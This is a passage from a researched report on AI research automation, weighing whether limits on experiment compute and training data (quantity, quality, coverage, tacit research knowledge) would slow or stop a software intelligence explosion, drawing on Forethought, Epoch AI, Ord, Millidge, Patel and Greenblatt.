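Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ mainly in whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Forethought thinks they don't have to. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can support more experiments on models of a given capability. Researchers might also learn what they need from experiments that use a shrinking fraction of the lab's compute.

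*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives some support to this reply. It lists 36 innovations used to pretrain two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the original research used. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year. Compute for training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, so experiments got larger but not as fast as the training runs they helped to improve.

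Half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s, an Nvidia chip that labs used widely from 2023. Researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, on one machine with eight older chips. Barnett projects that the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

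Published papers show only part of the compute that discoveries required, though. Barnett's figures leave out most failed experiments and much of the later work to check that an idea still helps at larger scale. They also omit secret innovations at the leading labs and everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Discovery therefore took more compute than the figures show, although researchers with less compute might have used it more carefully.

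Forethought also notes that over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. If such experiments had been essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it apparently did not. This is a good reason to doubt an elasticity near zero. If Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate were right, and the number of experiments had stayed constant, as they assume in their data, research effort would not have grown, however many people the labs hired.

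A weakness of the historical argument is that some of the measured progress may have come from the growth of training compute rather than from research.

### Improvements that need scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms for pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, all the innovations they tested, including the Transformer itself, made training only 7.9 times as efficient as training an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before the Transformer. Even with generous allowances for innovations they had not tested, the total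 efficiency gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they raised the performance both had to reach. Later refinements to the Transformer helped by about the same factor at every size. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they estimate that the switch to the Transformer made training 352 times as efficient.

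The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 OpenAI researchers used fairly small models to work out how labs should divide extra compute between larger models and more text. Their advice worked at the sizes they had tested but gave large models too little text. DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022 with the Chinchilla scaling laws. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 scale, assuming labs had followed the original advice.

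These two changes and some smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360-fold. The two changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, which gives each doubling equal weight. A further factor of 6.5 is unexplained and could come from better data or innovations missing from the analysis.

If training compute stopped growing, labs would keep the efficiency they have at their current scale, but existing algorithms would no longer become more valuable each year as runs grew. Past gains give a rough estimate of how fast efficiency would still improve. At 2023 scale, improvements other than the switch to the Transformer add up to about a tenfold gain. If labs made all of them in the six years after the Transformer appeared in 2017, these gains averaged about 1.5-fold a year. Adding the unexplained factor raises this to about twofold, still below the threefold used to calibrate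 the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Another discovery as important as the Transformer would raise the rate.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is fixed at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Automated researchers could then find even more efficient algorithms, but capability would not rise further until the lab got more chips.

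Limits on compute could also make new algorithms harder to find, because a major improvement may look unimpressive in a small test. The evidence is mixed. Small experiments can mislead, as the mistaken advice of 2020 shows. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage using models with no more than 29 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards. A series of small runs can therefore reveal that an idea improves with scale, if researchers look for the trend and it continues.

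Gundlach and colleagues' own estimate relies on such a trend, extended from about 10^16 to 10^22 computing operations. When they vary the measured difference in scaling by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain. However, more careful tuning might have improved the LSTM's performance, and the analysis excludes reinforcement learning and all innovations after 2023.

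Labs may also have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were looking for them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a lab expecting much more compute next year has little reason to study how to get the most from a small training run. If its compute stopped growing, it could have its researchers, human or AI, look for methods that suit a fixed amount of compute.

This reply is plausible, but the past decade offers only modest support for it. Many academics had little compute and good reason to look for methods that needed little, yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress at the smallest scales was slower than the improvement in hardware. However, an automated lab would have more researchers than academia did and a far larger, though fixed, budget, and nobody knows how many improvements remain to be found at that scale.

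### What more and better researchers could do with the same chips

Forethought expects abundant AI labour to improve the choice and size of experiments. AI researchers could think through many more ideas before testing any, design tests that answer several questions and stop failing runs early. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by its models and its staff. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025.

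Choosing experiments better can save a lot of compute, but only up to a point. If one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, a researcher who always picked the right one would get ten times as many improvements from the same chips. Going faster than that would require smaller experiments or ideas with larger effects. Agents' early plateau in METR's NanoGPT test suggests that their judgement is still far from perfect.

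Some research needs hardly any experiments. In Barnett's list, 9 of the 36 innovations used negligible compute, often because they did the same mathematics faster and researchers could check them without training a model. Forethought argues that AI progress needs only one good route, so if large experiments become a bottleneck, labs could work on better software for running existing models, or on methods they can test with little compute.

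However, the improvements that researchers can find with little compute may be limited. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level programs that run calculations on chips. If these already achieve 50% of the chips' potential, even perfect programs would only double the speed of the calculations. Several improvements of this kind might therefore produce only a temporary burst of progress.

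Forethought also questions the use of evidence from other industries. Epoch AI had cited a study of American manufacturing that found an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital. Applied to AI research with equal weights on the two, this would limit progress to five or six times its current pace. The economic estimates Forethought knows of imply limits between 2 and 100 times the current pace.

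These numbers come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion could raise it by a factor of thousands. The studies also compare different numbers of workers, not smarter or faster-thinking ones. In a survey cited by Forethought, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. Elasticity estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whatever they have in abundance, which automated researchers might do within weeks.

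This is a strong case against using the manufacturing figure, but it does not supply a better one. Forethought thinks the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, mainly because it finds it hard to believe that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than 30-fold. But how much those researchers could achieve is the point in dispute. The doubts about extrapolation also apply to Forethought's range.

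Forethought concludes that compute would probably not stop an explosion in its early stages, because different elasticities within this range give similar results at first. The results are similar with ten times the labour, when effort rises 2.8-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 3.2-fold at 1. With 1,000 times the labour, however, effort rises 10-fold at 0.83 and 32-fold at 1. Compute could therefore be a serious constraint well before the later stages.

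Overall, Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that better algorithms alone could raise effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year. That would exceed even the highest estimate of the total gain in pretraining efficiency from 2012 to 2023. A much smaller acceleration would still matter and is presumably more likely.

### How fast labs' compute is growing

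Assuming a fixed stock of chips is a simplification, since labs are adding compute quickly. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew faster than this capacity, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. It estimates that the whole world's compute grew about threefold in 2025.

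Spending on compute kept growing fast in 2026. By November, Anthropic's was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that a lack of money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to expanding compute.

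Each year, this growth raises the limit on how much research a lab can do. But if useful experiments have to grow in size with the largest training runs, and those runs grow as fast as the lab's total compute, the lab cannot run more experiments than before.

The leading labs may also be unable to keep expanding their compute faster than the chip industry grows. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the total. For the world's total to grow fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its investment annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this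 would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

AI labour is growing faster than computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of its chips rose 2.6-fold. By October 2026, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

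Coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute rose 100-fold in early 2026. OpenAI cannot sustain that pace for long, because agents and experiments use the same supply of chips. The share could rise 100-fold again only if it was still below 1% after the first rise. As that share grows, running more agents will leave fewer chips for testing their ideas.

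## Kinds of data shortage, and what data has contributed so far

A lab may own billions of lines of code and still lack examples that would teach a model to plan research, so the size of its datasets doesn't reliably show whether it has the data it needs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage.

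### Quantity, quality and coverage

Suppose a lab wants an agent that can do the work of its researchers. It has 1,000 RL environments in which the agent repairs a broken training script. If the agent would keep improving with more scripts of the same kind and difficulty, but the lab has no more, the lab's data shortage is one of quantity.

If the agent already repairs nearly every script, or repairs them clumsily, more data of the same kind will add little. The lab then needs examples of harder repairs, or demonstrations by its best engineers. This is a shortage of quality, because the data cover the right skill at too low a level. Removing poor examples also raises quality, so a smaller dataset can be better.

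The lab may also have a shortage of coverage, with no data on how researchers choose which experiment to run. Published papers describe the experiments researchers ran, but rarely the ones they considered and rejected. Forethought gives a similar example from finance, where a dataset may contain finished spreadsheets but not the steps an analyst took to build them.

A gap in coverage matters less when skills carry over from one kind of work to another. If practice at repairing scripts also taught a model good research judgement, a lab would not need separate data on judgement. Forethought thinks that RL has generalised only to a limited extent so far, and that labs have abundant data on coding but much less on research judgement. If generalisation stays limited, a lab may need data for most parts of AI research before it can automate the whole. It could get that data by recording its researchers'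 screens or building environments for each part of the job.

In 2026, models write most of the code at the labs while people still supply most of the main ideas, which fits this account. But a lack of examples may not be the only cause, because research judgement is also hard to score. A lab with plenty of examples might still struggle to train models in it.

### Data from the world and data from compute

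Some data has to come from the world, because computation alone can't show how a particular hospital schedules its operations or which of two answers users prefer. A computer can generate other kinds of data by itself. For example, the rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from the results. Much of programming and mathematics is similar, because a program can check the answer.

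AI research falls somewhere between the two. A lab has to run a training experiment to learn its result, but it can do this on its own chips. The lab can therefore use compute to produce data about which experiments work, but not about how customers will use the finished model.

The simplest way to use compute in place of data is to train on the same text more than once. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the text on the web grows by about 3% and compute for pretraining grows fourfold. They tested what a lab could do with unlimited compute and only 200 million tokens. (A token is the fragment of text that a model reads or writes in one step.) The usual approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model eventually made results worse, because the models began to memorise their training text.

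It helped to use a penalty on large weights about 30 times stronger than usual, which discourages memorising, and to train several models separately and average their predictions. Kim and colleagues extrapolated to unlimited compute and estimate that combining the two changes requires 5.17 times less text than the usual method. In a test on mathematical text, several models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than one model trained in the usual way on 73 billion.

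A fivefold saving would not last long at current growth rates. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a lab that quadruples its compute should double both its model size and the amount of text. With text growing by 3% a year, the saving would cover about two and a half years of growth. Repeating text also helps only with a shortage of quantity, since it does not add skills that the text lacks.

Labs can also have a model write new training data. For example, it might attempt a mathematics problem many times while a program discards the wrong answers. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed only 3% as much compute to train.

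This looks extremely efficient because the 3% leaves out the teacher's compute. Epoch AI points out that estimates of training compute usually count only the smaller model. Distillation does little by itself to advance the frontier, since it needs a more capable model to copy. Synthetic data can do more if a program can check the results, or if the model produces better work by thinking for longer. But Forethought notes that, with current methods, purely synthetic data often works less well than a mixture that includes some human data.

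### How much a model learns from one attempt

Reinforcement learning turns compute into data more directly, because the model trains on its own attempts. In Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated how little information this yields. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the amount we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

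In pretraining, the model sees the correct next token after every prediction. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of the text. Ord therefore estimates that for most of the run, each token supplies about 3 bits of new information.

In RL, a model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a grade. Ord estimates from figures for DeepSeek's R1 model that an attempt at a hard reasoning problem takes more than 10,000 tokens, so a pass-or-fail grade gives less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. For a software task that takes a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an agent writes a million tokens, so the grade gives less than 1 bit per million. On these estimates, pretraining offers about 30,000 times as much information per token as the reasoning problem and 3 million times as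 much as the software task.

The amount also depends on how often the model succeeds. *Bits per sample*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the maximum for a pass-or-fail task with success rate p:

information per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An attempt gives 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, and still gives 0.88 bits at 70%, the rate at which one of Barber and Denain's interviewees would discard a task. At one success in 128, an attempt gives only about 0.07 bits. In Patel's simplified model, seeing the correct answer to a task with that success rate would give log₂ 128, or 7 bits, about 100 times as much as one attempt. This helps explain why a lab might pay experts to demonstrate tasks that its model can rarely do.

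Ord's figures are upper limits on what a model could learn from either kind of training. Ord also accepts that some bits are more valuable than others. For example, knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), AI researcher Beren Millidge uses this difference to explain why RL works so well in practice. Millidge observes that RL can produce large gains in as few as ten training steps. A model that instead learns to imitate its own successful attempts gets a signal from every token, yet it usually improves less. Millidge argues that this is because most of the information in text has nothing to do with success at the task, whereas an RL score measures success directly.

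But Millidge agrees with Ord that RL provides little information. RL therefore works only if the model nearly has the skill already. Labs prepare for it with "mid-training", in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the behaviour they want. RL can then greatly improve a skill that earlier data introduced, but it is poorly suited to teaching one from nothing. Ord similarly expects RL to improve models greatly in the areas that labs choose to train, but to improve them less in other areas than pretraining used to. Both accounts imply that compute can make up for a shortage in the quantity of data more easily than for gaps in the skills it covers.

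Some training methods can also reduce the number of attempts a model needs to learn through RL. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method for tasks that return an explanation of what went wrong, such as an error message. The model uses the message to work out what it should have written, and learns from the difference at every token. The method learned from fewer attempts than standard RL in tests of scientific reasoning, tool use and competitive programming. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines pass-or-fail scores with token-by-token feedback from a stronger model, but a frontier lab may not have a stronger model to use.

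Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much compute to answer. The estimate is based on OpenAI's early reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the evidence on RL scaling is thin, and that RL has probably become much more efficient since those models.

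### When a data shortage is really a compute shortage

Labs can turn compute into data, so a shortage of one can appear as a shortage of the other. If a lab lacks expert demonstrations, it can have its model make more attempts. It can also buy demonstrations when it lacks chips, because models learn more per token from them than from their own attempts.

To train the agent that has to learn which experiment to run, the lab could build tasks in which the agent predicts which of two proposed experiments will improve a model more. The lab needs the experiments' results to grade the answers. It may have some in its records, but for new ideas it has to run the experiments. A thousand such new tasks would take 2,000 experiments, and if the ideas matter only at large scale, the experiments would have to be large too. The lab's shortage of coverage would then have become a shortage of experiment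 compute.

For any skill that a computer can grade, the limit on data therefore depends on how much compute it takes to produce one more useful example. Data is a separate bottleneck only where extra compute produces no useful examples, or so few that recording the world or paying people is cheaper.

### How much algorithmic progress was better data

The same overlap affects estimates of past progress. If a newer model needs less training compute than an older one partly because it learned from better data, the reduction looks like progress in algorithms.

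Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that data accounts for much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Millidge compares Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, with Meta's Llama 2, from 2023. Their designs and training methods are almost the same, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Millidge credits its training data, which is larger and includes huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions about facts. Microsoft's small Phi models, also trained on carefully chosen and synthetic text, improved a lot without growing much. Millidge also notes that labs were paying data-labelling companies large sums, which they would be unlikely to do if better data made little difference.

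These comparisons are some evidence that better data helps, but they do not isolate its effect. Qwen3 was also trained on more data, which takes more compute. Some of its advantage may also be limited to benchmarks, because training on data that resembles them can raise scores more than it raises general ability. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark tests.

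Millidge admits that the argument rests mainly on experience in the field and that there have been some real advances in algorithms, including the RL methods behind reasoning models. Millidge proposes testing the argument by training old and new designs on old and new datasets with the same amount of compute.

The threefold yearly efficiency gain used in many forecasts comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses more than 200 measurements of how well language models predicted Wikipedia and newspaper text. It separates gains from using a given amount of data more efficiently from gains from using a model of a given size more efficiently. Data efficiency contributed much more. Between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, it accounted for about 6% of the improvement in prediction, compared with less than 1% for efficiency with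 model size. Bigger models and datasets accounted for the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues cite this result as a reason to think that data will not become a bottleneck. They interpret it to mean that new algorithms have let labs get more out of the same amount of data, so better algorithms might continue to make up for a fixed supply.

But a model can need fewer examples either because its algorithm learns more from each one or because each example is better. Ho and colleagues state that their method cannot distinguish these explanations, so the result is equally compatible with Millidge's view. Ho's article for Epoch AI also calls the split weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the estimated gain to model size. The estimate of the total gain was much more stable.

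Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gain in pretraining to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, and found a smaller role for data. They cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though the researchers who made the comparison reported a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. Even if better data produced the whole 6.5-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could not explain, it would account for only 19% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

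However, the experiments did not vary the training data, and they measured how well models predict text, which is a better way to compare algorithms than datasets. A model trained on carefully chosen mathematics may become much better at mathematics but no better at predicting ordinary web pages. Data could therefore have a much larger effect on the skills labs want than its low share suggests.

### An experiment that separates the two

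Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of the test Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published method for building and training a model, and a public dataset. They trained models using combinations of these methods and datasets, then compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

At the largest compute budget tested, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and switching from the 2019 method to the 2025 one had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two thirds of the combined gain. The yearly gains were 1.51-fold for data and 1.24-fold for methods.

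Together, the newer dataset and method improved efficiency by about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain we would get by multiplying their separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination, data accounts for about nine tenths of the joint gain when we count it before the method, and about half when we count it after. Either way, this is better evidence for Millidge's view than the comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2, because the compute budget was the same for the old and new datasets and methods.

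Its main weakness is the small scale of its experiments. The largest runs used 10^19 computing operations, about a thousandth of the 2023 level in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis. At that size, much of the benefit of the Transformer's successors may not appear. Many improvements in methods also kept very large training runs stable, which let labs use more compute. Patel and Han suggest that carefully selecting data may help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from worse text.

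The choice of benchmarks also matters. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, which contains web pages that Reddit users recommended. The Pile had broader coverage, but the test consisted mostly of general questions in English, so that breadth did little to raise its score. The datasets might have ranked differently on a programming test.

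Patel and Han also left out most of what labs have recently spent money on, including synthetic data, expert demonstrations and RL environments, so their result doesn't show how much data contributed to progress after 2024. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely explanation for recent gains, because capabilities improved in a year when training compute grew little. Without much growth in compute, algorithms that work better at larger scale would have had little extra effect.

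### What the split does to forecasts

Suppose that better data accounted for half of the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, measured on a log scale. Because efficiency gains multiply, data and algorithms would each have made training about 1.7 times as efficient per year (the square root of 3). Over five years, extrapolating the whole gain gives a 243-fold improvement, while extrapolating only the gain from algorithms gives about a 16-fold improvement.

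The table repeats the calculation for other shares. The 19% is the upper figure from Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, and two thirds is the share in Patel and Han's experiment. The 38% assumes that data improved efficiency 1.51-fold a year, as Patel and Han found, but that the total gain at the frontier was threefold. The last column assumes that data stopped improving and that all of the measured research effort had gone into algorithms. It shows how much research effort would then have to rise with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index for progress to be self-sustaining.

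| Share of the gain from data | Yearly gain from algorithms alone | Gain over five years | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0x | 243x | 15% |
| 19% | 2.4x | 86x | 19% |
| 38% | 2.0x | 31x | 25% |
| Half | 1.7x | 16x | 31% |
| Two thirds | 1.4x | 6x | 46% |

The threshold would probably rise by less than the last column shows, because a lab could move researchers who now work on data to algorithms if data stopped improving. The total rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's newer best guess is tenfold a year. Losing half of that gain, measured on a log scale, would still leave 3.2-fold a year, slightly more than the total rate the older forecasts assumed.

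These figures apply to the case where data stops improving altogether. If AI can improve data as fast as people have, the forecast of threefold progress holds, whatever the split. Forethought accepts that its forecasts were too aggressive if better data produced much of the past gain and will now be harder to get.

Selecting data looks like work that AI could take over. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, notes that automated researchers could train models on many selections of text and keep the selections that work best. But most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and better filtering can improve the data drawn from a fixed archive only so much. Each comparison also takes compute for experiments.

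Other improvements are harder to automate. Expert demonstrations take people's time, and more AI researchers would not increase the number of experts. AI could write its own demonstrations, though improving them may become harder once they match the best human work. It could also build RL environments, but as of October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed most tasks of this kind.

Progress from better data may still depend less on larger training runs than progress from new designs like the Transformer. Epoch AI considers it possible that better RL environments alone could drive a software intelligence explosion, although some data improvements may also work best at large scale. If progress from data does depend less on scale, a large contribution from data would weaken the argument that training compute will hold AI back, but only if AI can keep improving the data.

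## Whether a lack of data would delay or stop the acceleration

A shortage of data could delay the point at which AI can do the whole job of a human researcher. It could also make each improvement harder to reach once AI already does the research. Labs could get past a delay by waiting and paying for more data, but a shortage that got worse as AI improved could prevent progress from accelerating at all.

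### What researchers know but don't write down

Much of what good researchers know is tacit, meaning they use it without being able to state it fully. For example, an experienced researcher may glance at the graph of a training run and suspect a bug, or drop a promising idea because it resembles one that failed years ago. The essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* calls such abilities part of the "dark matter" of large research projects. It argues that nobody really knows how to train models to have research taste or come up with ideas.

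Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that models become good at what they get to practise, and that for most kinds of work they have nothing to practise on. Coding is an exception because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. For other kinds of work, the internet mostly contains descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting models to code as well as they do today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other skills are in that position now.

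AI research is only partly in that position, since a lot of its code and most of its older methods are public. But in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Reed lists skills that people learn mainly on the job, including designing experiments, coordinating dozens of lines of research and running very large computing clusters. Only a few companies run such clusters at the frontier, and they have little reason to publish how they do it.

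In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel explains why labs can't leave such skills to reinforcement learning alone. RL needs occasional successes to build on, so labs first pay people to demonstrate the work. Patel thinks they need huge numbers of expert demonstrations in "every single field and skill", with at least hundreds of experts for each skill. He points to the range of jobs that data companies advertise, including specialists who polish Word documents. These adverts show what labs find worth buying, which may be more than a model needs. But even a few hundred experts in research judgement would be hard to find outside the labs' own staff.

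Will DePue, in *A Stargate for Data*, also considers coverage the main constraint. He believes that current methods would make models as good at accounting or legal advice as they are at software engineering if labs had equally complete data on those fields. On this view, a lab that wants an automated researcher mostly needs to collect data on the parts of a researcher's work that its existing data doesn't cover.

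Data on research judgement is difficult to collect partly because researchers disagree. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers rate 135 research proposals written by a model. Each researcher scored proposals alone, discussed disagreements with a colleague and then revised the scores. The resulting test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher confidently preferred one proposal by a wide margin. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested in August 2026, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance.

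Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion and a filter for confidence raised this to 68%, and keeping only pairs with wide gaps in score raised it further. A lab that recorded its researchers' first opinions would therefore get mostly noise. The cleaner judgements took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each pair in the test. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons would take about five years of one person's work, which a large lab could easily supply. But the comparisons would teach a model which proposals researchers like, and researchers may be wrong about which ones will work.

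Safety research is also unusually hard to judge. A lab can test a proposal for faster training by running it and measuring the result, but there may be no such test for a proposal about the risks of future systems. So *TASTE* probably overstates how hard it would be to teach models to judge the research that makes AI more capable.

Another way to get trustworthy grades is to ask people who already know the answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gives an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper and has the paper's authors grade its work. The researchers tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each test uses up an unpublished paper and some of its authors' time, so the method is better suited to evaluating agents than to training them, which takes thousands of graded attempts.

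### Whether practice on small research tasks is enough

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks labs can train much of the skill directly. In an August 2026 debate with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, he describes an environment in which a model gets eight H100 chips and has to train the best small language model it can. In other environments, the task could be to train an image classifier or a video generator. The results are numbers, so a program can grade them, and labs can build a great many such tasks.

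Greenblatt thinks AI research is in some ways easier to practise than mathematics. Someone trying to make training twice as fast can see when they are halfway there, but someone with a half-finished proof may not be able to tell whether it will succeed. Improvements to training also tend to add up without interfering with one another.

Whether this practice would produce a good researcher depends on how well the skills transfer to large, expensive projects. Greenblatt expects the transfer to be good but not amazing. Reed is more pessimistic because of how companies build environments now. At Mechanize, a start-up that sells environments, an engineer may spend a week on one that corrects a single failure in a leading model. Reed thinks labs would not need such piecemeal work if RL taught general skills, and Patel draws a similar conclusion from labs' purchases. But labs would also buy specialised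 environments if skills transferred moderately well and direct practice worked better, so the purchases do not show that transfer is weak.

Patel gives discovering scaling laws, the rules for how a model improves with size and data, as an example of a skill that small tasks may not cover. A model asked to lower the error of one small network can earn a reward within hours by adjusting that network's settings. Studying how error changes across many networks is useful only later, when someone trains a much larger one. An environment that rewarded such a study would need long episodes and a lot of compute.

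Greenblatt replied that AI research depends less on deep ideas than on good infrastructure and a feel for technical details. He thinks researchers could have got interesting results in mathematics by applying RL to GPT-3, years before reasoning models appeared, if they had tuned the training well. He also said that today's models lack good researchers' feel for such details. People rarely write down this skill, which he considers the most important. A model could acquire it by running many experiments of its own, but that would take compute.

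Patel had expected expert data to be a severe bottleneck, but after the debate he thought Greenblatt had made a good case for a large speedup. Greenblatt's median forecast is four or five years' worth of AI progress in the year after full automation, which he expects around 2030 or 2031.

### Recording researchers at work

Labs can also try to capture tacit knowledge by recording people as they use it. The Information reported in 2025 that some AI researchers had begun recording their own work so that models could one day learn to do their jobs. They wanted these models to have transcripts of every meeting and a record of every decision made on a computer.

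Meta announced a broader programme in April 2026. Its software logs US employees' keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements in certain work applications and takes occasional screenshots, according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). A spokesperson quoted in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) said agents need real examples of people doing things like navigating dropdown menus. So the stated aim is to teach agents ordinary computer use, though the recordings could also include research.

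Collecting enough hours of recorded work would not take long. Forethought points out that if 1,000 people in a job recorded themselves for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. A lab with 1,000 technical staff could do this on its own.

The harder problem is that recordings, like published papers, mostly leave out the options that researchers considered and rejected. Suppose each of the 1,000 staff makes one important research choice a week. Four months of recordings would contain about 17,000 choices, with results only for the options they picked, and some of those results would arrive months later. A model that imitated the choices would learn to choose about as well as the staff. To choose better, it would also need results for some rejected options, which would take extra experiments.

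Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, AI would need months of recordings to begin, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. He thinks many such delays could lengthen the takeoff by several years. Chip manufacturing is a harder case than AI software, where most of the work is already done on computers and a lab can repeat a failed attempt within days. But learning how to use a new kind of data would take time in either field.

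Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, agrees that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. But he thinks progress can speed up before AI acquires every skill. He marks the start of a software intelligence explosion at the point where a lab would make as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. The AIs would still be worse than people at some parts of the job, especially those with little data, and in practice people would keep doing those parts.

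Davidson guesses that the two together would supply perhaps ten times as much research labour as people alone. If labour has a weight of one half, this would make software progress about three times as fast and AI progress as a whole about twice as fast. As in Tadepalli's model, the tasks left to people would limit any further speedup. So a lack of data on research judgement could hold progress at a faster but steady pace until AI learned that judgement.

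### Davidson's case that progress would still accelerate

Davidson's main argument concerns a future period when AI does most of the research on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Past progress relied on ever larger datasets, and a lab with fixed training compute could not keep multiplying the amount of data it trains on. Davidson replies that forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate improvements in software, which by definition let a lab get the same capabilities from less compute and less data. The forecasts never relied on datasets continuing to grow. Researchers can also run more experiments without more data, because they can use the same dataset in each one.

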